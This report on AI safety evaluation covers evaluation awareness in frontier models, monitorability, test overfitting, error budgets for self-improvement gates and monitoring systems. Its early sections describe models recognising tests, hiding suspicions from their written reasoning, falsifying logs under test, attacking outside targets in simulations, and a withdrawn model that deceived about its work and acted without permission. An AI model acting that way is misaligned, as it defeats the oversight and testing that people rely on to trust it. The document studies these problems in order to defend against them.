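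A reusable holdout would give accurate scores on these tests, but it wouldn't stop the model from recognising the prompts. Adding a million more prompts wouldn't help either if the model recognised them at the same rate.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. A model shows evaluation awareness when its written reasoning mentions that it may be in an alignment test. According to details OpenAI gave in March 2026, this part of the training rewarded only capabilities and came before any safety training. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment tests, although the training included no such tests, and stayed at zero in capability tests.

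When researchers afterwards asked the model to tell real transcripts from tests, it hadn't become significantly better at doing so. OpenAI suggests that training may instead have made the model more inclined to consider whether it was in a test. OpenAI also found that the model reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, which it calls "metagaming", and saw the same increase in more recent training runs.

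Measurements from 2026 suggest that evaluation awareness is now common in some tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Apollo separately tested Astra in six environments. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a different kind of measurement, in which Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as in its text.

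| Model | Measurement | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning, replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
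| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal activity, main behaviour tests | About 29% of transcripts |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into one trend, but both direct comparisons found more awareness in the newer model. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 also voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

A model's written reasoning can leave out much of its awareness that it is being tested. In tests of Mythos Preview, 6.5% of turns showed this awareness only in the model's internal activity, while the model wrote about it in just 1.1%. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and says the model doesn't always put it into words.

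Awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. In several of OpenAI's alignment tests, o3 kept misbehaving at a high rate as its metagaming increased during training. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may even take more risks. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

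### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Most of these measurements rely on a model writing down what it suspects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes.

OpenAI tested this partly under ordinary conditions, without encouraging the model to hide anything. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. It did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence the second model needed. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of that difference to flaws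 in the tests.

OpenAI stresses that its concerns come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But it warns that if future models show similar declines, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

The decline also makes evaluation awareness harder to track across versions. If the share of samples that mention tests falls from 9.6% to 5% in the next model, the cause may be less frequent evaluation awareness or simply shorter samples.

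### Three explanations for a better score

One OpenAI result shows how hard a good score can be to interpret. A test called Log Falsification strongly pushes the model towards a goal and checks whether it will falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons or just not to write its metagaming down. In March, the company was still working on how to distinguish the two.

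A better score can mean that the model improved, that the developer overfitted the test, or that the model behaves differently when it is being tested. More than one of these can be true at once. The table shows what each explanation would predict on its own.

| Check | The model improved | The developer overfitted the test | The model behaves differently under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or held-back prompts | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds if the model recognises these too |
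| Observation in ordinary use | Behaviour matches the score | Behaviour is worse than the score | Behaviour differs from the score |
| Suppressing internal awareness of testing | Little change | Little change | Behaviour changes |

Fresh tests are the best check for overfitting. OpenAI wrote two of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, so it couldn't have trained Astra on them. In one, a second model denies the model being tested permission to run a command. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the obstacle is a warning such as an access error, and the failure rate was 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. These results are good evidence against simple overfitting, but a model may still recognize a new test as a test. Fresh tests can also be small. OpenAI found that Astra also did much better than Sol on the replacement for ExploitBench,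 but that test has only 20 flaws, so each is worth 5 points.

**Held-back tests** are prompts that the developer writes in advance and keeps sealed. Unlike fresh tests, they let the developer use the same prompts on versions made months apart. But they have to stay secret, and each use reveals something about them. Public tests leak more easily. Anthropic lowered two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-research test, after finding more cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. Each score fell by only 0.24 points. For one of them, Anthropic reran 11 affected problems with the leaks removed, and the model still solved 8.

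**Observation in use** is the most direct check for a model that behaves differently under test, but serious failures are rare and some appear only after release. OpenAI replays real coding tasks to find them earlier. The replay flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's, a larger difference than chance would easily produce. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol, and 57% fewer after excluding tasks in which either model wrote about being tested. This is evidence against test awareness as the main explanation, although the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The replay also isn't perfectly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 50%.

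Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can help when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so in its text. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse. The model may be less careful when it doesn't suspect a test. But wondering about a test may also be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would wonder about tests with real users too. When OpenAI tried a similar intervention on o3, pushing the model either towards or away from treating a situation as a test sometimes removed misaligned actions. OpenAI concluded that the distinction between evaluation and deployment wasn't the right one for o3.

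Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra is aligned, because the model's evaluation awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

### What it costs to renew a test

Developers can limit overfitting by replacing their tests, but scores on a new test aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one. OpenAI has retired prompt-injection tests on which recent models score close to the maximum, and it keeps adding harder ones. It warns that scores from earlier system cards generally can't be compared with its latest results, because policies, graders and data change.

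Even a small revision to a test can matter. OpenAI published results for the denied-command test on 3 September and for a slightly updated version on 22 September. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5% on the first version and 7.3% on the second. Some of the difference could be chance, but 2.3 percentage points is more than twice the tolerance in the earlier worked example.

If the developer in that example replaces the test every five iterations and runs only recent versions on each new test, no single test will show a loss of more than about 2 points, and the total loss of 10 points won't appear in any report. If each new test is slightly easier than the last, the model could even seem to improve at each replacement.

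The choice of new prompts can also favour newer models, because developers often build tests from cases that their current model handles badly. For example, if two equally safe models each fail on 5% of all prompts and have 60% of their failures in common, a test made only from the older model's failures gives the older model 0% and the newer one 40%.

OpenAI's jailbreak test has some of this bias. Attacking models wrote its prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects low scores for those models. On prompts about high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. Astra also did better against attackers that OpenAI hadn't used to train it, so much of the improvement is probably real, but the gap in refusal rates is a poor measure of its size.

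If OpenAI turns failures seen in real use into new tests and then improves its models on those tests, it may select for models that misbehave only when nobody is watching. OpenAI says it has become significantly more cautious about overfitting to such tests, though it still considers them worth running.

Rerunning old versions on each new test makes scores somewhat comparable again, provided the versions really are the same. In its card, OpenAI compares Astra with the previous one or two generations, but notes that the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it first released. When a reader follows a model's behaviour from card to card, both the test and the reference model may therefore have changed.

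Another option is to keep a small set of old prompts unchanged and use it only at full evaluations. A set of 1,000 prompts would easily reveal a fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 88% but could miss a fall to 97%.

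## Error budgets and proven limits for automated gates

Even on fresh prompts, a candidate that breaks the gate's rule sometimes passes by luck. Even if such a mistaken pass is unlikely in any one test, it is likely to happen at least once over a long series.

Here, a candidate is unsafe if it breaks the gate's rule. If each of 100 unsafe candidates has a 1% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the conventional 5% error rate, it is over 99%.

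The risk is lower if most candidates are safe. If a share u of the candidates is unsafe and each unsafe one passes with probability q, the chance of at least one mistaken pass among N candidates is:

1 − (1 − uq)^N

With q at 1% and N at 100, this chance is 39% if half the candidates are unsafe and 9.5% if a tenth are. But an automated loop can try many more candidates, and with 1,000 of them, a tenth unsafe, the chance is back at 63%.

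The share of unsafe candidates also affects how likely an accepted candidate is to be unsafe. Suppose safe candidates pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones pass 1% of the time. About 1 in 720 accepted candidates is unsafe if a tenth of all candidates are unsafe, but about 1 in 10 is if nine-tenths are. The share of unsafe candidates could well rise during a long series of retraining rounds, as the easy improvements run out.

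### Setting an error budget

An error budget caps the probability of passing at least one unsafe candidate over a series of tests. The developer gives each test an allowance, the highest acceptable probability that it passes an unsafe candidate, and chooses allowances that add up to no more than the budget. This works even if the tests aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities.

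If the series has no planned end, the allowances must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Allowances proportional to 1/n² do this, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. For a budget of 5%, the allowance for test n is 5% × 6/(π²n²). The table compares this schedule with two others that have the same budget.

| Test | Proportional to 1/n² | 5% divided by n(n + 1) | Equal shares over 100 tests |
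|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.030% | 0.045% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

Equal shares suit a developer who knows in advance that they will run at most 100 tests. The hundredth candidate then gets an allowance about 160 times as large as under the 1/n² schedule, but nothing is left for a 101st.

Every test uses up its share of the error budget, even if the gate blocks the candidate. Otherwise a developer could retry a bad candidate until it passed by chance, and the budget would count only the last attempt.

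### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will make it more useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replaced the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. They released the method in October 2025 and have since revised the paper. It works as follows:

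1. The developer, or an AI system, proposes some changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule, the way of sampling test cases and the statistical test.
3. It numbers the test and sets aside the allowance before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on the same newly sampled cases, and accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance.
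5. It records the result, counts the allowance as spent, and makes its next proposals from whichever version is now current.

The system being improved must not be able to change the scoring, the test data, the statistical test or the record of the budget.

A pass certifies that the candidate's true average score on the kind of cases in the test is higher than the current version's. The developer can certify either a particular trained model or a training procedure. A certificate for a procedure covers its average result over many random runs, so a single run could still produce a worse model.

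With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the gate never accepts a change that fails to improve the score, however long the series lasts. The tests can depend on one another, since each candidate comes from the version accepted before it. But every test must be valid given everything that happened earlier, so nobody may choose a candidate using the cases it will be tested on. The rule allows no margin for declines, so the true score can't drift downwards if the gate makes no mistakes and the scoring stays the same. The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, since a gate that blocks every change also satisfies it.

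A developer can't use this rule directly for a property it only wants to preserve. Most updates aren't meant to raise the refusal rate, so a gate that required an increase each time would block almost all of them. If the gate allows small drops, they can accumulate again. The developer could instead compare each update with the first version and apply the budget to that comparison, which would cap the chance of ever accepting a model more than, say, 1 point worse than the first.

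Smaller allowances require more evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of cases n that is enough for a candidate with a true gain of μ to pass with probability 1 − β when the allowance is α:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 1 percentage point and an 80% chance of passing, this comes to about 197,000 cases for the first test on the 1/n² schedule, 467,000 for the hundredth and 938,000 for the millionth. The hundredth test needs only 2.4 times as many cases as the first, although its allowance is 10,000 times smaller. The size of the gain matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of cases needed. The formula is conservative, and a test designed for the particular data will often need fewer cases.

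### Fewer mistakes and fewer improvements

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a program that calculates integrals, where they knew exactly how good each setting was. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds. When the program adopted any setting that looked better on eight cases, 76.5% of the series had at least one mistaken pass. With the error budget, none did, and the program ended up solving 77.7% of its tasks instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Allowing each test an ordinary 5% error rate, with no overall budget, also produced no mistaken passes and almost the same final result, with slightly fewer evaluations.

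The budget made more difference in a set of artificial series. With a 5% error rate per test, the gate mistakenly passed a change in 3.35% to 3.95% of the series, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. Nearly all the mistaken passes it prevented involved changes that had no effect on the score, so they would have done no damage. The budget also blocked real improvements. Where the available gains were smallest, the gate accepted about 0.3 improvements per series with the budget and 1.3 without it.

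Each of these tests could use at most 512 observations. One of the small gains had a 29% chance of passing a test with a 5% allowance, but less than a 5% chance with the tenth allowance in the budget. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the tenth allowance could raise that chance above about 15% without more observations.

Their only certified run with a neural network had two tests. They trained an image classifier, then trained copies of it further at different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. The best copy was 11.9 points more accurate than the original on 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, and it passed. A candidate trained from that model had scored 0.4 points higher in development. In the test it was right on 401 draws that the current model got wrong, but wrong on 405 that the current model got right, so the gate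 blocked it.

This run shows that developers can carry out the procedure with a real model, but we can learn very little from two tests about error rates over a long series. The certificate also covers accuracy only on that pool of images, because every draw came from it. Wu and colleagues no longer count several improvements from their earlier experiments as certified, because the lower bounds on those gains were below zero.

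### Error budgets for harness changes

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built this kind of budget into a larger system at JPMorgan Chase. The base model stays fixed while the agent edits its harness and adjusts how often it uses each of several strategy instructions. "Anytime-valid" means the developer can check the results as they come in and stop at any point without raising the error rate. With an ordinary test, repeated checking gives an unsafe candidate extra chances to pass.

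The gate for harness edits runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction, because an agent with a new harness may produce data unlike the data used to judge it. It accepts the edit if the result is no more than a set tolerance below zero. If that tolerance is above zero, small losses can add up over successive edits. Sengupta doesn't prove that the gate is safe in this setting. The statistical results behind it assume that data arrive independently of the agent, but this agent generates its own.

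On 52 software repair tasks, the full system solved 28 instead of 24 with the model GLM 5.2, and 34 instead of 29 with a GPT model. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the difference. Sengupta also left out the gate for harness edits to save time, so these runs didn't test it.

An agent that edits its harness to fix its failures may get worse at tasks it used to do well. To limit this, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Two-Gate rule, which requires a large enough gain on the failed tasks and a small enough average change on the others.

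Suppose an agent fails on 30% of tasks, and the rule allows its expected score on the rest to change by 5 points on average. If that change were all loss, it would lower the overall score by 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points. The gains on failed tasks must therefore raise the overall score by more than 3.5 points, plus a margin for measurement error. If the error probabilities for all the steps add up to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the gains the rule guaranteed. This holds even if each step depends on earlier ones.

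The rule cannot approve improvements to very good agents. If an agent fails on only 4% of tasks, a candidate can gain at most 4 points, but the rule is still based on a possible loss of 4.8. Cai and colleagues' second rule measures how much each candidate actually loses, so it can approve these improvements, although it needs more evaluation as the remaining gains get smaller.

A gate with too little data can be safe mainly because it accepts almost nothing. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a language model generated 288 harness changes for data-science coding problems, and the gate accepted only 2 after validating each change on 48 tasks. When the researchers ran the agents three times on each of 56 other tasks, about 95 of the changes appeared to meet the target. That estimate is uncertain, but further runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks for one change that the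 gate had blocked. On the original 48 tasks, the lower bound for that change's gain from failed tasks was 3.8 points, below the required 5.

### A proven limit for classifiers

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can control its total risk forever and still let a system keep improving. Let fₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe candidate at step n, and sₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

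- Finite total risk: f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … has a finite sum.
- Unlimited accepted improvements: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … grows without limit.

The main theorem concerns a gate that classifies each candidate from some set of measurements, or features. It assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap, so that wherever the gate finds safe candidates it could also find unsafe ones. It also limits how strongly any measurement can favour safety. Under these assumptions:

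sₙ ≤ C × fₙ^β

C is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1, and both depend on the overlap. If fₙ shrinks as 1/n² and β is 0.75, then sₙ must shrink at least as fast as 1/n^1.5. The sum of the sₙ terms is therefore finite, so the gate eventually stops accepting improvements.

For example, suppose the gate scores each candidate, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. If the gate accepts 3% of unsafe candidates, it can accept at most 19% of safe ones. If it accepts 0.0003% of unsafe candidates, it can accept only about 0.02% of safe ones. With the 5% budget and the 1/n² schedule, the gate would accept an average total of about 0.5 improvements over an endless series, even if every candidate were safe.

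The theorem covers only allowances that shrink at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p > 1, which excludes slower schedules such as 1/(n ln² n), even though its sum is also finite. With the best possible classifier, such a schedule can in principle meet both conditions. Sengupta's allowances shrink at this slower rate, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Another of Scrivens's results is more useful to a developer who plans a finite number of iterations. It gives the maximum number of safe candidates that any classifier can accept on average for a given total risk, whatever schedule the developer uses. The table assumes the same two bell curves, one safe candidate per step and a total risk of 1.0. Split evenly over 100 steps, that risk gives each unsafe candidate a 1% chance of passing, as in the example that gave a 63% chance of a mistaken pass.

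| Steps | Most safe candidates accepted, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

With a total risk of 5% instead, the gate could accept only about 1.1% of safe candidates. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may still be good enough for a short series with a large risk budget.

### A verifier that avoids the limit

Scrivens also describes a gate that meets both conditions. The developer starts with a model known to be safe by some margin m, then finds an upper bound L on how much the model's behaviour can change per unit of change in its weights. Any candidate whose weights are within m/L of the starting model's must also be safe, so the gate only has to measure that distance. It never accepts an unsafe candidate if L is correct and the original safety check covered the situations that matter.

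The verifier succeeds because it has better information. Scrivens instead attributes the difference to verification being fundamentally unlike classification, but the verifier also sorts candidates into two groups. No candidate within the safe distance is unsafe, so the overlap assumption is false for a gate that can measure that distance. The theorem is best read as a limit on gates whose measurements can never rule out that a candidate is unsafe.

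*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion paper, tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed the two conditions. One accepted 37% of the unsafe changes and 42% of the safe ones over 500 steps. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. These results show that the classifiers were poor at this task, but the results are weak support for the theorem, because any gate that accepts unsafe changes at a constant rate, however low, breaks the first condition over an endless series.

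The verifier accepted all 500 changes in its own run without error, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had judged. At that larger size, a typical change would have been about 21 times the safe distance, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them.

Scrivens also tried the method while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. The gate accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and the safety check found no violations. The method let the model move further from its starting point by checking a new version and measuring later distances from it, which it did 42 times. Scrivens could only estimate L for this model and multiplied the estimate by five for caution. The proven values of L cover networks with up to 17,408 parameters. The result also depends on the safety check, since a stricter one with 50 prompts caught 20 violations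 that the simpler check couldn't detect.

### A candidate that contradicts the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can serve as a gate that always reaches a decision, accepts every improvement and accepts only improvements, for all possible candidates. More data can't remove this limit.

The proof uses a candidate program that contains the gate's code. Suppose the current program gives a wrong answer. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then gives a wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. A standard theorem about computation guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.

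Randomising the gate doesn't avoid the limit. If a randomised gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, calculating its chance of accepting each one would give an error-free gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. A gate that remembers earlier decisions can misjudge different candidates at different times, but there is always at least one that it misjudges. The theorem doesn't apply to gates that consult people.

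The requirements are impossible to meet only in combination. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, and a gate that requires a proof can safely accept some good updates while rejecting others. The theorem also rules out very little when the number of candidates is finite, because some program gives the right decision on all of them, although the developer may have no way to find it.

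Developers can also avoid the contradictory candidate by giving every program a time limit. The gate then has to run each candidate for up to that limit, so a candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would never finish in time. Moser and colleagues show that if a finite set of proposals contains one that improves the time-limited score, an exhaustive search can find it.

The time limit can also hide lost capability. A program might solve all 20 tasks in a test but take too long on each, so it scores 0. If each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the slow tasks, then after ten rounds the score has risen from 0 to 10 while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 20 to 10. Every pass was correct under the gate's rule, so an error budget would record no mistaken passes.

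This can happen without anyone cheating and without the program having any information about the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough. They don't know how fast the gap could grow if the system that proposes updates adapted to the schedule of those longer tests.

### How fresh evidence changes the limit

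The Statistical Gödel Machine can keep its total risk at 5% and continue to accept improvements. This is compatible with Scrivens's theorem, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two results assume that the gate has different amounts of information about each candidate.

Running a classifier with a fixed set of features on the same candidate again gives no new information. When its error allowance shrinks, the only option is a stricter cutoff, which also blocks more safe candidates. A gate that runs the candidate on fresh, independent prompts can use more prompts instead. This makes the measured scores more precise, so the scores of safe and unsafe candidates overlap less.

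The table shows the effect for 100 safe candidates when each unsafe candidate has a 1% chance of passing. It assumes that every safe candidate has the same true gain and every unsafe one has none. Separation is the distance between the two groups' average measured scores, in standard deviations.

| Prompts, compared with the first row | Separation | Safe candidates accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
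| 1x | 1 | 9 |
| 4x | 2 | 37 |
| 9x | 3 | 75 |
| 16x | 4 | 95 |

With about 29 times as many prompts as in the first row, 80% of safe candidates would pass even the hundredth test, where the allowance is 0.0003%.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit in their own approach. If each test can use only a fixed number of yes-or-no observations and the allowances have a finite sum, the gate will accept only finitely many changes in an endless series. Their result doesn't establish when the last acceptance will occur, and a developer can avoid the limit by using more observations in later tests. In earlier work on medical software, Feng and colleagues saw approvals slow down for the same reason.

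Shrinking gains will probably be a bigger obstacle than shrinking allowances. If later improvements are a tenth as large as the early ones, detecting them takes about 100 times as many cases at the same allowance. For a planned series of 100 tests with equal shares of a 5% budget, Wu and colleagues' conservative formula requires about 324,000 cases per test to detect a 1-point gain. A developer might be able to run that many cases if refusals are graded automatically, but not if experts have to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

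These six papers on self-improving systems are preprints with no sign of peer review, whereas Feng and colleagues published their study in the journal *Biometrics*. Moser and colleagues verified their three main theorems with proof-checking software, which makes a mathematical error less likely but doesn't bring their assumptions any closer to how developers train models.

### Harms outside the certified measure

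An error budget applies only to what the gate measures. If a developer certifies only that each new model is better at coding, the model can refuse fewer harmful requests after every update even if the gate never passes a model by mistake. Wu and colleagues say that accounting for errors can't fix a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a change in the evaluator.

The average can also rise while a few tasks get much worse. If an update raises the score by 2 points on 98% of tasks and lowers it by 40 points on the other 2%, the average rises by about 1.2 points, so the update counts as a true improvement under the gate's rule. The budget counts all mistaken passes equally, whether the accepted change has no effect or makes the model dangerous.

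The developer can add more measures and require a candidate to pass on all of them. This doesn't use up the error budget faster, because an unsafe candidate still has to pass the test for the measure on which it is unsafe. But good candidates will fail more often. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

Adding measures also works only for harms that someone has thought of. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update could have passed a gate with a very strict error budget, because no release test measured sycophancy.

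## Ways to limit change between full evaluations

Limiting how much a model changes between full evaluations can reduce harms that the developer's gate doesn't measure. There are several ways to do this, but each still lets the model drift in at least one way.

### Twenty-six weekly versions

Suppose a developer retrains its model every week and runs a full evaluation every six months, or about every 26 versions. As in the earlier worked example, the model starts by refusing 98% of harmful requests, each iteration lowers that rate by 0.4 percentage points, and the gate allows a drop of up to 1 point from the last version. Every version therefore passes the gate, and by the next full evaluation the model refuses only 87.6% of harmful requests.

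The table shows what one additional rule would change if the developer uses 10,000 fresh prompts per version each week.

| Additional rule | When it first takes effect | True loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | Week 26 | 10.4 points |
| Full evaluation after eight iterations | Week 8 | 3.2 points |
| Full evaluation when the measured loss since the last one exceeds 2 points | Usually week 5 or 6 | 2.0 or 2.4 points |
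| Gate also compares each candidate with the first version, with a 1-point tolerance | Usually by week 3 | Up to 1.2 points, in a candidate that the gate blocks |

Earlier full evaluations limit the total loss only if the evaluators also compare the model with the first version or with a fixed minimum. If they approve the model in week 5 and the developer then measures change only from that version, the model can lose another 2 points before the next evaluation. After 26 weeks it is still 10.4 points worse than the first version, because each approved version becomes the new reference.

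### Keeping the first approved model

Testing the first approved model beside every candidate reveals small losses as they add up. Storing a copy costs little. Running it on 10,000 prompts a week adds about 260,000 answers over six months, which is cheap for short questions but expensive for agent tasks that take hours. The developer also has to keep the original harness working, because running the old weights in the new harness measures only the effect of retraining, while users get the combined effect of retraining and harness changes. Even with the original harness, comparing candidates with the first version doesn't protect improvements made after it, as the medical simulations showed.

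Comparing a candidate with the last version can still catch a large change in one step. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. If the same regression had been spread over ten small updates, each update might have passed a comparison with the one before.

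### Capping the total change

A cap on change since the last full evaluation would catch that kind of gradual regression, provided the developer measures the right behaviour. The main drawback is false alarms. If a developer tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 0.1% weekly chance of a false alarm, there is a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks. Wider limits would produce fewer false alarms but allow more real drift before raising an alarm.

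When the model reaches the cap, the developer also has to decide whether to keep updating it while evaluators work or block all updates until they finish. Blocking updates limits drift more reliably but delays repairs to the version people are already using.

### Counting iterations as well as months

A limit on the number of iterations applies regardless of test results, so it offers some protection against changes that nobody measures. It also ties the timing of full evaluations to how often the developer retrains. A developer that retrains daily would produce about 180 versions between full evaluations six months apart. A limit of eight iterations would require a full evaluation every eight days. METR says that even its time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so the developer would have to retrain less often.

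In the weekly schedule, a two-week evaluation after every eighth iteration would pause retraining for two weeks in every ten. The developer could keep training during the evaluation, but the results would then apply to a model two versions old.

An iteration limit without a time limit is easy to get around. A developer could combine four weekly updates into one monthly update, so that eight iterations would take eight months instead of eight weeks. It could also leave harness changes out of the count, even though they can affect behaviour more than retraining does.

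### Responding to rapid progress

A developer can also bring the next full evaluation forward when capability rises quickly. If capability doubles every four months, a trigger set at 1.5 times the last measured level takes effect after about ten weeks. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same trigger takes effect after about five weeks. This reduces the risk from long intervals, but only while the test can still measure improvement.

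According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new model in research to improve its successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a significantly more capable model.

If training took no time at all, a 14-day wait would allow up to 13 generations of models in six months, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow three, and a 90-day wait two. The longer wait would give evaluators much more time, but it has the same weakness as other relative triggers. Across 26 weekly versions, each might not be "significantly" more capable than the one before it, so none would trigger the wait. The law would need to require a comparison between each version and the last one that completed the wait.

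### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring lets a developer respond to bad behaviour without waiting for the next full evaluation. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI described the new system in August:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When they find a possible problem, increasingly powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
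3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity.
4. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under those limits, a model could keep working for an hour after the system first found a problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research systems can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Most of the possible delay therefore comes from finding the problem and deciding how to respond.

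OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring, which overstates the share. Every 100 hours of monitored computing requires about 20 more for monitoring, or a sixth of the combined total. Training also involves computing that isn't inference, which the 20% estimate doesn't cover. OpenAI told reporters that it wouldn't bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

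False alarms are another drawback. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools, not just those of Astra. But models can become harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a more efficient design in which part of its reasoning isn't in natural language, so people can't read that part. Monitoring also reveals little about abilities a model hasn't used, so it is a poor replacement for testing against a capability threshold.

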